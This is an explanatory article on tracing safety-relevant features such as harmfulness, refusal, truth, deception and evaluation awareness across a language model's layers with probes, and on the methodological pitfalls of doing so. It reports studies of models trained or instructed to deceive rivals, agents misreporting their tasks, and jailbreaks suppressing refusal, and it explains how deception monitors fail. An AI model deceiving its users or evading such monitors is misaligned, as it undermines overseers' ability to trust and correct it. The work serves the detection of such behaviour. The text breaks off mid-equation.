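# Tracing how safety-relevant features form across the layers of a neural network

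## What a layer-by-layer trace measures

A language model generates text by passing its input through a stack of processing steps called layers. A layer-wise trace is a curve showing the same property measured at each layer, in order of depth (the layer's position in the stack, often given as a percentage of the total). In AI safety research, the property usually relates to harm, such as whether a request is dangerous, a statement is false, or the answer being generated will mislead the user. Researchers use traces to decide where in the network to put a monitor, to find out whether a model that answered wrongly lacked the right answer or had it at an earlier layer and lost it, and to look for information that never reaches the output.

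The method came from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate small classifier, called a "probe", on the activations (the internal numbers) of each layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, almost never rising in between. In 2020, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced a different method for language models, the logit lens. It takes the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for possible next words, and applies it at intermediate layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the sort of guesses this usually produces as diffuse in early layers and narrower towards the final output, though with exceptions.

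### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Transformers, the dominant design for language models, keep one such vector at each token position and revise it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms what stands at that one position. With h(l) for the vector that enters layer l:

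h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

The attention term depends on the vectors at this position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward term depends on h(l) plus the attention term. Real models also rescale the vector before each step. Barez and colleagues leave this rescaling out of their formula because, for a given input, it mostly reweights the contributions.

Counting layers from 0, the vector that enters layer 20 is the original token vector plus forty additions, all in the same coordinates. That is why it makes sense to ask at which layer a feature appears. If each layer replaced the output of the one before, a quantity measured at layer 10 might have no counterpart at layer 11. In a running sum, whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it, and subtracting the vector that enters a layer from the one that leaves it gives that layer's contribution.

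### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's situation, that the network represents internally. Researchers usually model it as a direction v in the residual stream, and measure its strength by the dot product v·h(l): multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Because the stream is a sum, the score is a sum too:

v·h(l+1) − v·h(l) = v·attention(l) + v·feed-forward(l)

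Suppose a toy stream has two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, 0) has a score of 0.6 along that direction. If the next layer adds (0, 2), the score rises to 2.2, of which that layer contributed 1.6.

A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations for each of two classes of examples and subtract one average from the other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a separate direction this way at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth, using 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

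The linear approximation seems to work well for truth. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with nonlinear ones in three model families on four datasets, and their layer-wise curves were almost indistinguishable. It is less clear that a feature has only one direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) erased the direction that their deception probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure. They counted about 20 usable directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A trace along one direction may therefore follow only one of many readable versions of a feature. Barez and colleagues also list features that do not fit the linear picture, which they treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

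Two of the six features that recur in the safety literature, harmfulness (the request would cause harm) and refusal (the model is about to decline), are easy to confuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made refusal the standard example of a feature with a direction, and later work often used that direction to measure harmfulness too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can refuse an instruction that it represents as harmless.

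Truth concerns whether a statement is correct. Deception requires more than a false statement, since a model with wrong information can state a falsehood without deceiving anybody. Deception is also the feature whose existence is most in doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) expects by default that simpler kinds of deception will each have their own mechanism, in which case no single signal would accompany them all. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's false belief, and it may be closely related to lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, that the two behaviours depend on overlapping sets of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step.

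Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a prompt is a test rather than ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, with the same task framed as a test in one prompt and as ordinary use in the other.

### From one prompt to a curve

Suppose a user writes, "I'm certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Which city is the capital?" At every layer of a 32-layer model, a researcher applies a probe for "the user has asserted something false" to the last token of the prompt. The scores in this example are invented.

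At layer 3, the vector mostly reflects the question mark and the words near it, and the probe returns 0.5, no better than a guess. By layer 20, attention steps have brought in "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" from earlier positions, feed-forward steps have added what the model has stored about Canberra, and the score is 0.9. At layer 30, many of the additions help select the next word, and the score has fallen to 0.8. Despite these later scores, the model may still answer "Sydney". The trace for this prompt is the 32 scores in layer order.

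Published traces usually summarise many prompts at once, and some have roughly this shape. Boxo and colleagues had models from the Qwen 2.5 family argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was close to 50% in early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The peak was around 80% in the larger ordinary models and 90% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Probes on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance. The models argued for wrong answers because the prompt told them to, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception.

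The late decline differs from the result in ResNet-50, where the probes kept improving up to the last layer. That network's last layer has to separate exactly the categories that the probes were predicting. A language model has to produce the next token, which doesn't require deception to stay easy for a probe to detect until the final layer.

Accuracy depends on the threshold used to separate the classes, so many traces plot AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is what random guessing would get, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives four deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC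 is 0.85.

A working monitor also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this probe catches three of the four deceptive answers (a true-positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the five honest ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 50%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, ran the transcripts through an open model, and trained probes on one of its layers to detect misleading reports. The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Given 10,000 honest runs and 100 falsified ones, the 2% setting would raise about 200 false alarms and catch about 57 of the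 falsified runs. The layer with the highest AUROC may not be the best layer at the false-positive rate required for monitoring.

### Four claims that a curve may seem to support

If a trace climbs from chance to 0.9 at layer 15, the information is decodable there. The curve alone doesn't show that the information has the same form as at other layers, that the model uses it, or that layer 15 computed it. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

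**Decodable** means that a probe can read the information, but the probe may be reading something else that correlates with the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary user prompts in the format of a benchmark, and standard probes then classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next also doesn't mean that the network has created new information. Alain and Bengio point to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: if Z is computed from Y alone, and Y from X, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Later layers make information about the input easier for a linear classifier to read, but cannot add to it. In a transformer, this limit applies to all the token positions taken together. The information at a single position can increase, because attention can bring it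 in from other positions.

**Same form** means that the same direction carries the feature at layers 15 and 25. Training a separate probe for each layer cannot show whether this is true, because each probe can find a different direction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) uses the term "representational drift" for the tendency of features to be represented differently from layer to layer. The residual stream has the same coordinates at every layer, but the model may use them differently.

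**Used** means that changing the information changes what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of component features. Some components mattered both to the probe and to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting those flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Deleting the same number of components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

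The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, probes recovered little of the count, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. A trace of probe accuracy could therefore peak where the information no longer affects the answer and stay low where it does.

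**Computed here** is the claim that needs the most evidence. A rise at layer 15 might come from a calculation in that layer, from attention copying a result already held at another token position, or from a change of format that makes the feature easier for the probe to detect. The layer where a change becomes visible is at best the latest layer where its cause could lie. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which pressure moves a model from the correct option D to the wrong option A. The logit lens first shows A ahead of D at layer 17. But copying the layer-16 activation from an unpressured run into the pressured one raises the probability of D again, so the pressure had already affected the model by layer 16.

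### What the different uses require

Monitoring only requires that a feature be decodable, since a filter that reliably flags deceptive answers is useful whether or not the model relies on the signal the filter reads. Anthropic reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict when models with a deliberately trained hidden behaviour were about to act on it, with AUROC above 99%. The probes were trained on generic examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" or "no". A trace adds a way to choose which layer to probe. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers usually either trust the rule of thumb that middle layers are richest or try every layer. Trying every layer can require many probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480, one for each of six datasets at each of its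 model's 80 layers, to select six.

It takes more to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has it and overrides it. If the model in the Sydney example never represents the user's claim as false, it probably needs the fact. If the signal that the claim is false is strong at layer 20 but the model still answers "Sydney", the model had the fact and something later overrode it, so teaching it more geography would not help. This diagnosis assumes that the model can use the layer-20 signal, so *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked sycophantic answers through the layers with the logit lens, then swapped activations at a critical layer between prompts with and without the user's opinion. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, can produce a similar split. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal,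 but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them.

Auditors look for what a model represents but does not say. Anthropic does this with its Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Applied at each layer, the lens gives a list of unspoken words that changes from layer to layer. Auditors have to be careful when they find nothing, however. Barez and colleagues call it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

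## Choosing the examples, the labels and the token to read

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples in its training data. If every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless one is a command, a classifier that only detects question marks will score perfectly, and its trace across the layers will have nothing to do with harm. Researchers make such mistakes before they train the probe, when they choose the examples, the labels and the token whose activations it reads.

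### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ in the target property and, ideally, in nothing else. Suppose harm shifts the average activation by a vector a, phrasing a request as a question shifts it by b, and the two effects add up. If 90% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones are questions, the difference-in-means direction is a + 0.7b. If each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one of the same form, b cancels, leaving only a.

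*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, none of them taken from the four datasets later used to test the direction. The evaluation version of each prompt still has to refer to a test or benchmark, so the direction may partly reflect those words.

The property being studied is often correlated with the prompt's format. Evaluation prompts tend to come from benchmarks, with rigid layouts such as multiple choice, while ordinary prompts tend to come from chat logs. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the two by building all four combinations of purpose and layout. It also matched prompt lengths, because the benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the chat prompts 113. A probe trained on the usual contrast between benchmark and chat prompts flagged reformatted chat prompts as tests and missed every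 test written in a conversational style. The results were almost identical at all five layers reported, from layer 8 to layer 31, so a trace across layers would have been high and flat, and would not have revealed the mistake.

Training on all four combinations cut false alarms on reformatted chat prompts from 94.5% to 7.2% at layer 24. That test was fairly easy, however. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources.

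### Surface cues in probes for harmful prompts

Harm is harder to isolate than layout, because making a request harmless usually requires changing some of its words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how much probes for harmful prompts depend on wording in *False Sense of Security*. They used seven datasets of malicious requests, four of ordinary ones, and models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes read the last token at the last layer and classified more than 98% of prompts correctly when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

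The probes mostly failed on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them to separate everyday instructions from one of two malicious datasets, then tested them on two others, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in these test sets. The format of the training data may explain some of this. One of the malicious training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas the everyday instructions and the AdvBench requests are mostly commands. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so it could have dropped partly because all the scores shifted on a new dataset, even if harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

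The controlled rewording is more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified 98.6% to 100% of the original prompts correctly. On the reworded prompts, whose correct label was now "harmless", accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their sentence patterns too, and accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, accuracy was 99.5% on the original prompts, 20.6% on the reworded ones and 96.0% on the paraphrases.

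Individual words also matter. Harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, set off false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets.

One weakness of the rewording is that some of the harmless prompts were odd English that still resembled the original, because GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements (one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes"). Even so, a sharp fall together with a recovery after paraphrasing is hard to explain if the probes had mainly learned harm.

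The most useful comparison for a layer-wise trace is between depths. On familiar datasets, probes at the first layer already scored 94% to 98%. The model has done very little processing by then, so these scores suggest that vocabulary and phrasing are enough for the task. On AdvBench, the probes detected 23% to 33% of requests at the first layer and 32% to 46% at the middle layer, with no consistent change after that. Some information that generalises seems to build up with depth, but scores on familiar data start too close to 100% to show it.

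When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, so these results don't show that the models cannot recognise harm. The training examples let the probes separate the classes in an easier way than by detecting harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Even when the examples have well-matched wording, a label can stand for two things. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so in ordinary data "harmful" and "refused" are nearly the same label. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* derives its direction from harmful and harmless instructions, but names it for refusal because removing it stopped models from refusing.

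To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for these requests lay closer to those of ordinary refused harmful requests or of ordinary accepted harmless ones. In a chat prompt, a template adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests grouped with the refused harmful ones, but at the last template token they grouped with the accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests grouped with the accepted harmless ones at the end of the instruction and with the refused harmful ones at the end of the template.

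Zhao and colleagues note that the second result could also mean the model misjudged those requests, in which case the last template token would still encode harmfulness, but wrongly. They tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. After a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. An accepting word therefore signalled harm, the reverse of the usual link. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as expected if that direction produces refusing words without changing the model's judgement. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

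The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B it peaked around layer 12 and dropped in layers 20 to 28. A trace labelled "harmfulness" and one labelled "refusal" may therefore look much alike in the middle layers and diverge later.

### Which token to read

Attention has to carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the same feature can appear at different layers in different positions. In the request "How do I build a bomb at home?", the vector at "bomb" can represent the object some layers before the vector at the question mark does. So if a feature's signal rises only in late layers at the final token, the model may still have computed it earlier at another token.

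Most studies read the last token because it can draw on the whole prompt. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared it with the first token and with an average over all tokens, and the last token gave the strongest harm signal. The first token can draw on almost none of the prompt, and an average includes many tokens that have little to do with the feature.

"The last token" can mean the end of the instruction or the end of the template, and each position has its own difficulty. An instruction may end in a full stop, a question mark or a word. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, a probe at the end of the instruction can learn the ending instead of the harm. The final token does not always matter in itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) replaced a final colon with a full stop and found that the direction for truth hardly changed, although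 the cue "Answer" at the end of the prompt did change it. But all the prompts in each version of the punctuation test ended in the same token, so that token could not help to separate true statements from false ones.

The end of the template is the same for every prompt, which removes this problem, but the activations there effectively use few independent dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated between 8 and 15 effective dimensions at that position in four models, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the content. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance. In one model, even directions known to concern morality overlapped with each other less than the chance threshold for that position, so a low overlap there can't show that a feature is absent.

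A third option is to read the response itself. Chua and colleagues averaged over the first 32 tokens of the response and found signs that the model detected harmful content that it had not detected in the prompt. But the model has already written some of the harmful text by then, so this method measures detection during writing, not before it.

The best layer and position can also vary between near-identical models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) searched for refusal directions across 16 layers and seven template positions in twelve small models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The most successful combination of layer and position met the paper's criteria in only five of the twelve models.

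### When two labels always agree

Zhao and colleagues could separate harmfulness from refusal because models make mistakes. If the training data contains no such mistakes, the two labels agree on every example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the truth is known to examine what a probe measures in that situation.

A system prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claimed to be an ally or a rival and asked for the bit. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. The prompt also supplied a new code each time (for example, L for 0 and K for 1), so that no letter always stood for the same bit.

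| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on ally trials, the honest contexts. In these trials, the secret bit and the rewarded answer are the same. A probe for "the bit is 1" and a probe for "the rewarded answer is 1" therefore get identical activations and labels, so training produces the same probe. Accuracy on more ally trials cannot show whether it has learned the bit or the rewarded answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

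The two interpretations make opposite predictions on rival trials, where one label is always the reverse of the other. By the definition of AUROC, the two AUROCs must therefore sum to one, whatever the model or layer. Suppose the probe gives two rival trials with bit 1 the scores 0.1 and 0.2, and two with bit 0 the scores 0.15 and 0.8. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. If the label is the rewarded answer, the positive and negative examples swap, the other three pairs count as correct, and the AUROC is 0.75. A truth probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 on these trials is therefore a good probe for the rewarded answer.

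In a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned from reward to lie on every rival trial, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations.

In one run on a 42-layer network, the jointly trained probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there to the end, so the truth was still readable in the later layers. The ally-trained probe was perfect at earlier layers but fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. Taken alone, that drop could be mistaken for evidence that the model represented the truth and then erased or hid it. A plausible explanation for the drop is that activations near the output increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give. With allies that answer is the truth, so the probe can learn to detect the answer instead,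 which gives the wrong result with rivals.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, whereas missing information would give an AUROC near 0.5. The jointly trained probe differs from that probe by more than a reversed sign, because it was trained to be right for allies as well as rivals. In four reward-trained models, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 with that of the ally-trained probe.

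The reversal can occur without reward training. In two models that were only instructed to deceive rivals, the ally-trained probe scored 0.015 and 0.019. Agreement between the labels also doesn't always produce a reversal. Two reward-trained models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and in those models the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969. Both seemed to deceive rivals about half the time, until Jayabahu split the results by the secret bit and found that they were ignoring it.

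### Refitted and frozen probes

A related problem arises when researchers compare prompts or models by training a new probe for each. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for dealing with rivals and left its weights unchanged. Probes trained separately on the ally trials of each of 14 prompt variants had AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, both the new probe and the frozen one classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials.

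So most of the apparent difference between prompts came from training a new probe for each one. A sudden drop in a trace that uses a separate probe at every layer may likewise come from a change in what the probe learned.

However, freezing a probe is not always better. Jayabahu also applied probes from the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit from other information. In the reward-trained Gemma model, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe tests only whether its original direction still works, so a new probe is needed to test whether any direction does.

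### How far the result goes

The main weakness of the experiment is that the prompt states the bit. The jointly trained probe may be reading a copy of the prompt carried along by the model, which would be little evidence of what the model believes. The version with an inferred bit partly addresses this objection, because its prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them instead of the bit. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the jointly trained probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to use reward training to make a model deceive reliably on this version failed.

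The joint probe was also trained on about 700 examples and the ally-trained probe on about 350, and no run used equal numbers. Sample size alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because a probe with too little data tends to score near 0.5, and the ally-trained probe scored perfectly at earlier layers with the same number of examples. The remedy is harder to apply outside a game because it needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving. The result also does not show that the model uses the information. Adding the joint probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 in 1,000 of the reward-trained Gemma model's answers truthful.

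The inferred-bit version also shows how a shortcut can change the layer at which a feature seems to appear. When the data contained only one form of the comparison rule, knowing which queue was longer was enough to predict the bit, and a probe scored 1.000 at layer 8. With both forms in the data, the score at layer 8 was no better than chance.

Wording had the same effect in another of Jayabahu's tests, where probes had to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. Jayabahu trained each probe on four wordings and tested it on a fifth. Four of the five wordings used telltale words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and probes tested on any of these had an AUROC of at least 0.969 at layer 8. On the one wording without such words, the AUROC was 0.404 at layer 8, 0.501 at layer 16 and 0.991 at layer 24. A researcher who had only the four wordings with telltale words would have placed the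 feature at least eight layers too early.

### A checklist before fitting

- Train a word-count classifier on the same prompts. If it does as well as the probe, find harder examples.
- Include cases where the competing labels disagree, such as harmful requests that the model accepts. If there are none, report both possible meanings of the label.
- Put harmless content into the format of the harmful examples. For jailbreaks, this means placing a harmless request in the same template.
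- Match the two classes for length and final token.
- Keep whole wordings and datasets out of training, and use them for the test.
- Describe the token by its role, such as "last token of the instruction". Templates differ in length, so "third from the end" is a different kind of token in Llama and Gemma.
- When comparing prompts or models, report a frozen probe next to the refitted ones, and treat an AUROC well below 0.5 as a sign that the label may be reversed.

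## Fitting a probe at every layer

Once a researcher has chosen the examples, labels and token, fitting the probes is mostly routine. Interpreting the resulting curve of probe performance across layers is harder. The curve can rise because the activation vectors get longer, peak at a particular layer by chance, or stay so close to 1 that the position of its peak means very little.

### The steps of a layer sweep

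Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They took 306 true facts and put each one after two different system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. The probe read only the words of the fact, which were the same in both versions. They cut off its last five words so that the sentence could still end in a lie. A sweep of this kind has six steps:

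1. Run every prompt through the model once and save the vector at the chosen token after each layer. For 1,000 prompts, this model gives 32 tables with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
2. Split the examples into training and test sets, keeping related examples together.
3. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training examples only. Otherwise a few columns with very large values can dominate the fit.
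4. Fit a separate probe to each layer's training table.
5. Score the test examples and calculate the AUROC at each layer.
6. Plot the AUROC against depth, with error bars and the score of a control probe.

Bajwa and Poesio repeated steps 2 to 5 five times, holding out a different fifth of the training data each time, a method called five-fold cross-validation.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If a dataset has five paraphrases of every question, all with the same label, and three land in the training set and two in the test set, the probe can score well just by recognising the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which probed for errors in a model's written reasoning, avoided this by assigning all versions of a question to the same fold. Splitting a contrast pair can instead lower the probe's accuracy, because the test example's closest neighbour in the training set has the opposite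 label. Bajwa and Poesio therefore kept pairs together. Holding out whole wordings or datasets, as recommended above, is stricter.

### Difference in means or logistic regression

The two usual probes both give each example a score w·x, where x is its activation vector, and differ in how they find the direction w. The difference-in-means direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. It takes one subtraction per layer and has no settings to tune. Bajwa and Poesio used it to compare layers because it was the cheaper of the two.

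Logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates the classes. With each label y written as +1 or −1, and z for the standardised activations, it chooses w to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·z)) + (λ/2)|w|²

The first term adds up a penalty for each training example, which is large when the example falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The second, the regularisation term, keeps the weights small. Bajwa and Poesio set λ to 10.

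The main argument for logistic regression is that it can cancel noise. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers. The first is higher by 1 on average in deceptive examples, and the second is unrelated to deception. Within each class, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference in means uses only the first number, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76 if the scores are normally distributed. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes much of the shared noise. The gap between the classes is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.6 and the AUROC rises to 0.88. With enough data, logistic regression finds this correction.

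The same flexibility is a risk when examples are scarce. About 245 of the 306 facts were in the training set, which makes 490 examples with 4,096 numbers each. With more numbers per example than examples, some direction will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training accuracy is therefore uninformative here, and regularisation and held-out data matter a great deal.

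Which probe does better can depend on which tokens are scored. On new deception datasets, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the other probe when they averaged the scores over tokens (0.722 against 0.679), but a lower one when they used only the last token (0.571 against 0.696).

Both probes are linear, so they can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that this is rarer than it might seem, because parts of the model also read the residual stream through linear maps, and any feature that passes through such a map must have a stable linear form. To test this, they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage. The model reached about 95% accuracy on modular division, but in runs where it learned an unusual solution, a linear probe on the same activations reached only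 about 20%. A flat trace from a linear probe could therefore mean that the information is present in a nonlinear form.

### A new probe at each layer, or one fixed direction

A layer sweep can produce two kinds of curve whose plots look the same. For a refitted curve, the researcher trains a separate probe at each layer l, which gives a direction w(l), and the score measures whether the label is decodable at that layer. For a fixed-direction curve, the researcher learns one direction, say at layer 20, and applies it to every layer. This measures whether the feature has the same form at each layer as it does at layer 20. Refitted and frozen probes differ in the same way when they are compared across prompts.

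A grid contains both curves. Each row is a probe trained at one layer, and each column is a layer where the researcher tests it. The AUROCs in this example are invented:

| Probe trained at | Tested at layer 5 | Tested at layer 15 | Tested at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Layer 15 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Layer 25 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The diagonal (0.85, 0.90, 0.92) is the refitted curve, and the bottom row (0.51, 0.78, 0.92) is the curve for a direction fixed at layer 25. The diagonal shows that the feature was already readable at layer 5, in a different direction from the one at layer 25. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that the feature appears after layer 5.

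In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made such a grid for the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from its choices how strongly it favoured each task, and trained probes to predict that value. For refitted probes, the correlation between predicted and actual values was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly to 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly.

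The directions changed much more than you would expect from this smooth curve. Probes from layers 2 to 17 formed one loosely similar group and probes from layers 29 to 59 another. Within the later group, cosine similarities were at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers, but directions from the early group were close to perpendicular to the later ones. Probes from one group also predicted poorly on the other group's layers. Gilg and colleagues describe the result as a single axis that is stable across most of the network, which is generous because the stable block starts around layer 26 and covers a little over half of the layers.

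The grid is more informative than the cosines alone, because two probes can work equally well with quite different directions. When Gilg and colleagues removed the main direction at layer 32 and trained a new probe on what remained, predictions for familiar kinds of task hardly got worse, but predictions for topics left out of training collapsed. Several directions could therefore work on familiar data, and the ones found by probes at neighbouring layers might differ by chance.

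The entries in a grid should be AUROCs or correlations rather than accuracies, because all the scores can shift past the original threshold from one layer to another while staying in the same order. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning can teach models to bluff, had the same problem when it applied a frozen probe to later versions of a model, and reported both the AUROC and the accuracy at the original threshold.

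If the researcher restandardises the activations at each test layer, the probe's weights on the original columns change, so its direction is no longer strictly fixed. Using the training layer's means and standard deviations at every test layer avoids this.

### Growing norms

Some traces show the score v·h, where h is the activation vector and v is the feature's direction, with length 1. This score equals |h| cos θ, where |h| is the norm (length) of h and θ is the angle between h and v. The cosine shows how large a share of h lies along v.

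Suppose the cosine is 0.1 at every layer, and the norm starts at 10 and grows by 4.5% per layer. The score starts at 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. After 32 layers, the norm is 10 × 1.045³², or about 41, and the score is about 4.1. The feature would look about four times stronger on the plot, although its share of the vector has not changed.

The growth rate in this example is realistic. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (StefanHex and TurnTrout, 2023) reports growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. Most of the other models tested also showed exponential growth over long stretches of layers, but in some the norm shrank in places.

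Part of the explanation is simple geometry. If a layer adds the vector u to the stream h, then

|h + u|² = |h|² + |u|² + 2 h·u

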